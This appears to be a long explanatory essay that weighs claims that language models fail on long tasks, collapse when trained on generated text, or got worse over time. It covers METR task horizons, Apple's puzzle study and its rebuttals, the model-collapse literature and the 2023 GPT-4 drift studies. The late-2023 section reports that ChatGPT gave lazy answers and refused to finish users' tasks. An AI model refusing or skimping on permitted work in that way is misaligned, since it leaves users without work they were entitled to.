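A k of 1 gives the old formula, while a lower k means that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The curves agree at the 50% horizon but differ a great deal away from it:

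| Length of task compared with the 50% horizon | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Long tasks are less hopeless than the constant rate implies, and short ones are less safe.

However, the curve alone can't show that the risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are difficult, with a half-life of one hour, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of sixteen hours. The agent then completes 0.4% of the difficult eight-hour tasks and 71% of the easy ones, for an average of 36%. If all tasks had the same constant risk, doubling their length to sixteen hours would square the success rate, giving 13%. The actual average is 25%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from easy tasks. The overall risk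 appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are compatible even with a risk that rises during each task.

Zhao shows that repeated runs can help. If the risk is constant within each task, and the runs are independent, then

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2t succeeds

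In the example, both are 25% for eight-hour tasks. If two runs both succeed more often than this, the risk must rise at some point during the task. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, they did, which is evidence against both Ord's constant risk and Hamilton's falling one. In a later release, the answer depended on how METR obtained the human times. The inference also assumes that an eight-hour task is like the first half of a sixteen-hour one, but METR never observed one task at two lengths. The pattern in the first release could also arise if human working time is only a loose measure of difficulty. So it is unclear whether an agent's risk of failing is higher early or late in a task.

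The tasks that models can complete have got longer. *Agent economics* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of the best agents in METR's 2025 data at about 2.5 to 5 hours. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with runs by a newer one, and found the newer agent much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Models' 80% horizons were still four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so length remained a serious problem for anyone who needed reliable work.

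LeCun's claim that long outputs must fail has been narrowed. It holds for outputs in which every token has to be right, the error rate is constant and nothing corrects mistakes. Models that still write one token at a time have improved, which is strong evidence against the conclusion that such models are doomed without a major redesign.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Each model usually had 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

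The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

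On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to near zero on large ones. As the reasoning versions approached that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

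Critics soon found that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three. The researchers had tested larger groups with the same boat and counted every attempt as a failure, so those results were not evidence of a collapse. In a revised version, they dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that a larger boat would change the problem too much. They also pointed out that their models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

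The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, but the shortest one for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table assumes ten tokens per move and, purely as an illustration, a constant error rate of 0.5% per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
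| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

With 13 or more disks, the list of moves alone exceeds the 64,000-token output limit. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this and removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain most of the collapse, which happened at seven to nine disks, where the list takes up less than a tenth of the limit. The first wrong move in those puzzles typically came well before the end of the list, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

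Accumulating errors might explain the failures on longer puzzles. Accuracy in the table seems to collapse between seven and ten disks, although the model is equally reliable at every move, because a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is correct. Exact-match scoring of arithmetic can create an apparent threshold in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which at a constant rate implies about 0.7% errors per move and 3% success with nine disks. At that rate, 25 attempts would produce no successes about 43% of the time, so its reported collapse at nine disks needn't mean that its error rate per move changed.

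Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 collapsed even at a temperature of zero. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also err when its most likely token is wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are a better argument against a constant error rate, because it made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes an alternative in which models correct their errors up to some level of complexity and then get rapidly worse.

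A more ordinary explanation comes from Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, who repeated part of the experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working through it. This would explain why the amount of reasoning fell, and perhaps why errors came sooner with 12 disks, but not why models failed with seven or eight.

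### A rebuttal with errors of its own

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, much of it written by the model Claude Opus. It pointed out that some of the river crossing puzzles were impossible and argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected the output limit. The first version assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Under this assumption, the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of moves, so 64,000 tokens were enough for only six or seven disks, which matched the point where the models had started to fail.

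But models write their answers as a single list of moves. The reply also gave five tokens per move in its text but used ten in its formulas. With a single list and ten tokens per move, the limit moves to 12 or 13 disks, and the corrected version concedes that most of the models had collapsed well before that. Lawsen then proposed that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. This fits Chan's observation for larger puzzles, but it differs from what the original calculation was meant to show.

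Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, but acknowledged in the corrected version that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so a correct program shows that a model has learned the algorithm, but gives little evidence that it could carry out thousands of moves by itself. Chan replies that a sensible person would write a program too. This is a good objection to the claim that such models can't reason, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding about carrying out the moves.

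The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke and had been alarmed by how many people took it seriously. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, used the paper's mistakes to defend Apple's study, and called the reply "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the River Crossing objection is correct and doesn't depend on the faulty token calculation.

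### The failures that remained

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat that holds two, which the models Apple tested had mostly failed. Size was a poor guide to difficulty in this puzzle, as the hardest cases were four and especially five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

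The Tower of Hanoi gave a different result. To remove the output limit, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle rather than the length of the output. The test rules out the output limit as the main cause, but solving eight disks this way still takes at least 255 valid moves, so small errors could accumulate as before.

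They also had two copies of the model take turns, which worked less well. These pairs began to struggle at four disks, and in most attempts they made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. Occasional slips in carrying out a plan can't explain that, so at least some of the failures had another cause.

A system called MAKER gives better evidence about accumulating errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that it solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER asks a model for one move at a time, discards responses that show signs of trouble, and keeps collecting answers until one is k votes ahead of the others. If there are only two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability p, then

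chance that the wrong answer wins = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If a model has a 0.99 chance (p) of getting each move right and answers once per move, it would make about 10,000 errors over the whole puzzle. If an answer must lead by four votes before it is accepted, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a hundred million, and the whole run has about a 99% chance of being perfect. This works only if the model's mistakes vary from one vote to the next, because a mistake it makes every time will win the vote.

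MAKER's success shows that a system can carry out a very large number of steps if it corrects errors before they spread. MAKER changed several things at once, so its success doesn't show exactly why the models Apple tested failed. But it is evidence against treating eight disks as a fundamental barrier, and every answer MAKER used still came from a model writing one token at a time. Apple's results on this puzzle still support the narrower claim that several models from 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred moves without a program or some outside check.

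### Answers that ran out of room

Apple's researchers could answer the objection about output limits because their program recorded the first wrong move. Most tests record only whether the final answer was right, so a model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that makes a mistake.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, measured how often this happens. They gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 mathematics problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response and the separate reasoning mode switched off. The prompt asked for the working first and the answer at the end, so a cut-off response usually had no answer to mark.

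| Models | Responses | Marked as not correct | Cut off before a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 450 | 77 | 49 |
| Two DeepSeek models | 300 | 75 | 5 |

Nearly two thirds of Qwen's apparent failures were unfinished responses. The two groups had similar numbers of failures but mostly failed for different reasons, which couldn't be seen from the accuracy scores. The same length limit cut off none of the 750 responses to a set of multiple-choice science questions, so a limit that doesn't affect scores on one test can distort them on another.

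Yang and Hou then reran the DeepSeek models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. All five cut-off responses now reached an answer, but only three were correct, so a model that reaches the token limit would not necessarily have succeeded with a higher one. Yang and Hou didn't give Qwen the larger limit on these problems, so it is unknown how many of its 49 unfinished responses would have been correct. They recommend reporting how responses ended alongside their accuracy before trying to explain the failures.

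## Model collapse from training on generated text

Errors might also accumulate from one model to the next, because developers take much of their training text from the web, where more and more of the text comes from earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this danger model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They claimed that models trained on earlier models' output first lose rare content, and that after enough successive models the output bears little resemblance to the original text and usually varies much less. They described this process as inevitable, even under almost ideal conditions. Mode collapse is a different problem, in which a single model gives nearly the same answer every time.

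### How a rare word disappears

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the original text exactly, and its training may be imperfect. But the main source is that every dataset is finite, which would cause errors even without the other two.

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 words contains "ptarmigan" once. A model that learns the word frequencies perfectly gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, then writes 1,000 words to train the next model. The chance that "ptarmigan" isn't among them is

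(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 37%

If a word that occurs once per thousand words in the original corpus is missing from a thousand-word generated sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model generates it. If the word appears three times in the sample, the next model learns a rate of three in a thousand. No later model is trained on the original corpus, so nothing pulls the rate back to one in a thousand.

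| Times the word appears in the original 1,000 | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If the process continues for long enough, "ptarmigan" has a 99.9% chance of disappearing and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only word left.

A larger corpus doesn't protect a word from being forgotten unless the word also appears more often. A word that appears ten times in a trillion words is about as likely to be lost as one that appears ten times in a thousand. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. Real language models are less prone to losing words than the model in this example in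 one respect, because they never give a word a probability of exactly zero.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

In their language model test, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a standard text dataset. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

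The fine-tuned model then wrote a continuation of each 64-token block of the text, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on this dataset and repeated the process up to a ninth generation. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text for training, but the models got only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of it at every generation. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

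The later models did get worse, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples. The models wrote their text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. This removes rare content however large the dataset is. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) lists low temperature and similar settings alongside finite samples as causes of this loss. Beam search also tends to produce repetition, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repeated phrases, but this made the later models even worse.

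### Keeping the old data

The proofs behind the claim that collapse is inevitable assume that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the data accumulate instead, so that each model trains on the original data plus everything its predecessors produced.

They answered this exactly for linear regression, which fits a formula that predicts a number from several inputs. The first model learns from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise added, and the next model learns from those. If the data are replaced, the noise from every generation stays in the model at full strength:

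error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

where n is the number of generations (counting the first model), d is the number of inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fitted formula by 1/i as much, and because the error is squared, it contributes only 1/i²:

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

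The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

Accumulation also gives later models more data to learn from. To isolate this effect, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output but gets as much data as in the accumulating case. In this third case, the error grows slowly but without limit.

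| Generations | Data replaced | Data replaced, with growing datasets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The losses, measured on real stories, followed a similar pattern:

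| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, replaced with growing datasets | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters) | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | not tested | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 (126 million parameters) | 1.71 | 2.23 | not tested | 1.59 |

Loss fell slightly when the data accumulated, but this doesn't prove that the generated stories helped, because the later models also trained for more steps. The comparison with growing datasets is more informative because the amount of data was the same. In that comparison, the models did better when their training data included the original stories and the output of every earlier generation.

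Sampling at a low temperature tests the effect of losing rare content, because it makes a model choose likely tokens more often. When new data replaced the old, the low temperature made the decline much faster. The model's loss reached 9.85 by the tenth generation, compared with 2.91 at the normal temperature of 1. When the data accumulated instead, the temperature hardly mattered.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so continued access to a fixed source outside the chain, rather than human authorship, protected the later models.

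### A fixed budget and a shrinking human share

Developers can't keep enlarging a training set indefinitely. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) let the data accumulate but trained each model on a random sample of constant size. In five settings, including the training of small language models, the error grew faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement. It usually levelled off, at a higher value than under full accumulation. This supports the idea that keeping old data helps, though it helps less when the size of the training set is fixed.

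A stronger objection comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also used linear regression, but with synthetic data that follow a slightly wrong pattern. When there are many more examples than inputs,

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is now the number of training examples, p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how wrong the synthetic pattern is. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so progress eventually stops unless p goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse.

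"Collapse" here means that adding data no longer helps. If p is 50%, the lower limit on the error is c²/4. If p is 1%, the limit is c²/10,000, and a model with that limit could still be excellent.

The two regression results differ because they assume different kinds of error. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' version, the only error in the synthetic data is random noise, and larger datasets reduce its effect. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a bias that stays the same however much data there is. Real language models probably have both kinds of error. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed generated stories into the training data of a GPT-2 model, its loss improved more slowly as the dataset grew. Based on their theory, they expected the loss to level off eventually, but the experiment had not shown this.

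The share of human text on the web is falling. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the increase is accelerating. Developers filter web pages and keep older collections, so this estimate doesn't measure the share in any developer's training set.

A falling share of real data doesn't necessarily cause collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies repeated estimates of a bell curve from accumulating data. It gives a condition that the synthetic share of each new batch must meet over time for the estimates to converge on the true curve. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) simulated a different simple model and found that repeated training could even improve on the first estimate while real data rapidly became scarcer, if the datasets grew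 fast enough.

Accumulating data doesn't always prevent collapse, however. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does under standard statistical assumptions, then constructs cases outside those assumptions where models learn correctly from real data but collapse rapidly when synthetic data accumulate. These cases don't show that language models violate the assumptions.

### When the average hides the loss

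*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging collapse by average error, because a developer trains only one chain of models. In the "ptarmigan" example, almost every chain loses the word, but its average share across many chains stays at exactly 1 in 1,000 because the rare chains in which it takes over balance the losses.

Keeping old data protects variety too, at least in simple cases. Kazdan and colleagues derived the average variance that remains when one repeatedly fits a bell curve to accumulating data:

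remaining share of the variance = sin(π/√m) / (π/√m)

where m is the number of samples added per generation. With 10 samples, about 84% of the variance remains, and with 100 samples about 98%. Under replacement, the variance shrinks to zero.

The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a chain of models to generate faces, and the error rose even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it was replaced. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The models could reproduce glasses in photographs given to them, so they hadn't lost the ability completely.

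Whether this counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight meanings, which fall into three groups:

| What researchers examine | What they count as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | Any increase; a catastrophic increase; growth without limit |
| The content that models produce | Variety shrinks to nothing; whole categories vanish or merge; rare content disappears; invented content appears |
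| The value of additional data | More data help less than the usual scaling law predicts |

Researchers can therefore disagree about the same graph. In a 2023 experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

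Shumailov and colleagues also mix several meanings of collapse. They define it by the loss of rare content and later of resemblance to the original, but they also prove a theorem in which the average error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this unlimited growth comes from a drift in the centre of the bell curve. The vanishing variance can add only a limited amount. In the 2023 preprint's version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, so performance worsened but the error did not grow without limit.

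Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that accumulating synthetic data won't cause a catastrophic rise in average error, but that some rare content will be lost. Several of them had also worked on the accumulation studies, so they were partly assessing their own results. They calculate that in a simple model like the "ptarmigan" example, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a word that appears only a few times could be gone within ten generations, even if the corpus is enormous.

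### Useful synthetic text

Developers now generate training text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such text as a standard component of training large language models and compares ways of producing it, using more than a trillion generated tokens.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary web text with web pages that a model had rewritten, either more clearly or as questions and answers, and with textbook chapters that a model had written from keywords.

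With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, but it caused no collapse. Textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss, though a mixture containing one third textbook-style text eventually beat web text alone.

The difference fits the proposed mechanism, because a rewritten page still carries information from its source, while a chapter written from keywords depends much more on what the generating model learned in training. However, the web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning it up. The experiment also covered only one generation, whereas model collapse is a claim about many generations.

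In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024), a small model's perplexity worsened as the share of purely synthetic text in its training data grew. But its average score on six tests fell only from 33.6 to 32.7 when that share rose from 25% to 100%. Variety in synthetic text seems to matter more as datasets get larger. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that synthetic text keeps helping at trillions of tokens only if developers generate it in several different ways.

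Checking the generated data can also bring in outside information. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained a model on its own images of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, the digits had badly degraded without a check but stayed clear and realistic when an outside verifier filtered the images. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) likewise argues that selecting good examples can prevent collapse. But Yi and colleagues also proved, for linear regression, that the model eventually converges to the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier is biased or lacks information about a subject such as ptarmigans, filtering won't keep that subject in the data.

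These results contradict the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a more precise rule for networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if errors can reach it from models with no stable source of information. A model that learns only from synthetic data can remain stable if its teacher learns from stable sources.

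### A threat to rare content

The claim about model collapse has been narrowed. Models get worse when each generation trains only on unfiltered output from the last, and the experiments with retained data and different temperatures support the proposed cause. The evidence doesn't support the larger claim that generated text on the web will make future models useless. Developers can keep old data, filter new data and add information through rewriting or verification, and models have continued to improve while the share of generated pages has grown.

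The threat to rare content is harder to dismiss. The image experiment suggests that models can stop producing rare details even if the original data remain in the training set. Nobody has measured this over many generations of large language models. Average loss would be a poor way to detect it, because content that is rare in the training text is usually rare in the test text too.

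## Claims that a chatbot had become lazier, worse or random

Model collapse is a worry about future models. Users have more often complained that a chatbot they already had was giving shorter, worse or less consistent answers. They usually had to guess at the cause, because such a change can come from a new version of the model, the instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, or the servers that run the model.

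### Did GPT-4 take a winter break?

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it was giving lazy answers and refusing to finish tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the complaints and said the change wasn't intentional. One popular explanation was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people work less in December. This is conceivable because a developer's instructions can include the date, and small cues can make a model imitate text from a particular time. For example, one model gave nineteenth-century answers after training on old names for birds.

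Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. Lynch gave the model the same coding task with instructions that gave the month as either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each. Willison quotes average lengths of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. If the date had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up less than once in four million tests.

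Some users had trouble reproducing the effect, according to CIO Dive. How much that counts against Lynch depends on how many answers they collected. Lynch's published figures imply that the answers varied in length with a standard deviation σ of about 630, since

212 / (σ × √(2/477)) ≈ 5.2

where 212 is the gap between the two averages and 5.2 is the test statistic that matches the reported probability. The effect is therefore about a third of the ordinary variation between answers. If it is real, a replication with 80 answers per month would find a significant difference only a little more than half the time. It would take about 140 per month to reach an 80% chance, and with 477 the effect would almost never be missing. A small replication that finds nothing is weak evidence either way.

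Even a perfect replication would leave most of the winter explanation untested. Lynch changed only the date, so this was a real intervention, but 477 answers to one prompt provide a lot of evidence about that prompt only. Lynch also compared only two months. If answers dated February or October were as short as those dated December, holidays would be a poor explanation. A 5% shorter answer is also very different from a refusal to finish the job.

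The timing also fits the theory poorly. If ChatGPT had learned to do less work around the holidays, the laziness should have ended in January without a fix. Fortune (2024) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, which suggests that the problem had lasted past the holidays and that OpenAI had changed something.

The evidence for the winter claim supports, at most, a small effect of the date on the length of answers to one coding prompt. Nobody has shown that this effect caused the complaints. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CIO Dive that the complaints fitted his earlier finding that updates to a model can change its behaviour in unintended ways.

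### A test in which every number was prime

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper, from July, reported that GPT-4 had correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated these figures. Many users already believed that OpenAI had secretly made GPT-4 worse to save money, and they took the paper as proof. Zaharia said that the researchers weren't suggesting this.

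Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton, noticed a flaw in the test. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) explained in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, all 500 numbers were prime. On any test of this kind,

accuracy = share of primes × chance of answering "prime" to a prime + share of composites × chance of answering "composite" to a composite

On a test containing only primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, although neither can tell the two apart. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task.

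Accounts usually leave out that Chen and colleagues revised their paper that October. They added 500 composite numbers of their own to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. Always guessing "prime" would have scored 50% on this test, so it can't explain the March version's result.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to rule out shortcuts, so they used only products of two primes above 30, which make up about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the whole range, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A crude rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime right and two thirds of the random composites, for a score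 of about 84%. It would also call every one of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, so a model that followed a similar rule would produce both teams' results. The match with GPT-4's score may be a coincidence, but the rule shows that scoring 84% doesn't require much skill at testing for primes.

### The steps that GPT-4 stopped writing

The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, including the easy ones, so it had apparently stopped checking them. Although the prompt asked the model to think step by step, GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]".

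Chen and colleagues also ran the test without the request for steps, and repeated the whole comparison on a second task, in which GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
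| Primes and composites, steps requested | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes and composites, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, steps requested | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |

When the prompt asked only for an answer, the decline on primes shrank from 33 points to 9, and the June version did slightly better on happy numbers. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the missing steps. The first version of the study was open to the objection that a model could score well by always giving the same answer. That objection doesn't apply to the happy number test, because the correct answer varied between questions and no single guess could score 83.6%.

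Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed the missing steps but gave them little weight, because they thought the March version had mostly listed steps without carrying them out. For 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to try and stated that none of them divided the number, without showing any division. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions, but they also found mistakes, such as a claim that 4,323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3. Both descriptions could be right about different answers. Writing out the steps clearly helped on happy numbers, at least.

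GPT-4's apparent loss of ability has another explanation. Its answers to these prompts did get worse, but mainly because it had stopped following an instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that abilities come mostly from the first, expensive stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an existing model, while regular fine-tuning changes when the model uses them. No one has yet found a prompt that makes the June version write its steps again and then measured whether its accuracy returns. Until someone does, it is only a good inference that the ability was still there. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, this is also little help to a user whose carefully tuned prompts have stopped working.

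### Right answers in the wrong format

The study's other famous result was about code. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The instructions were to return only code, but the June version added formatting marks around it, which chat windows use to display code neatly. These marks caused errors when the whole reply was run as code.

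Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had never checked whether the code itself was correct. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested again, and the June version's score rose to 70%, compared with 52% in March. The difference is only nine problems, which is weak evidence of improvement, but the results no longer showed a decline in coding ability. The formatting had still changed, and that would have broken any software that fed GPT-4's replies straight into another program.

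A change in format can also make a model appear to improve. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and then correctly conclude that the number was prime, and the researchers marked these responses wrong. By June, it reasoned before answering. Some of the rise in its accuracy on primes, from 49.6% to 76.2%, must have come from this change of order.

Researchers were still running into the problem in 2026. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) gave models tasks in 41 languages and asked them to write each action as the name of a tool followed by brackets. A program then searched the replies for that pattern. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote sentences such as "We will use Translate." instead, which the program did not detect. The model scored 0.023 out of 1 on Belebele, a reading test. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored 0.399.

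Pooled over the four tests with known answers, the overall score is simply the share of replies that the program could mark, multiplied by the accuracy on those replies:

| Worked examples | Replies the program could mark | Accuracy on those replies | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 81.3% | 1.7% |
| Two | 58.4% | 75.7% | 44.2% |
| Four | 61.2% | 74.2% | 45.4% |

Nearly all the improvement is in the first column of percentages. If the model had been learning how to do the tasks from the examples, one would expect four to help noticeably more than two, but on Belebele four did slightly worse. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that about three quarters of the replies without a readable action still named a tool, so a more flexible program could have recovered many of them with no change to the prompt.

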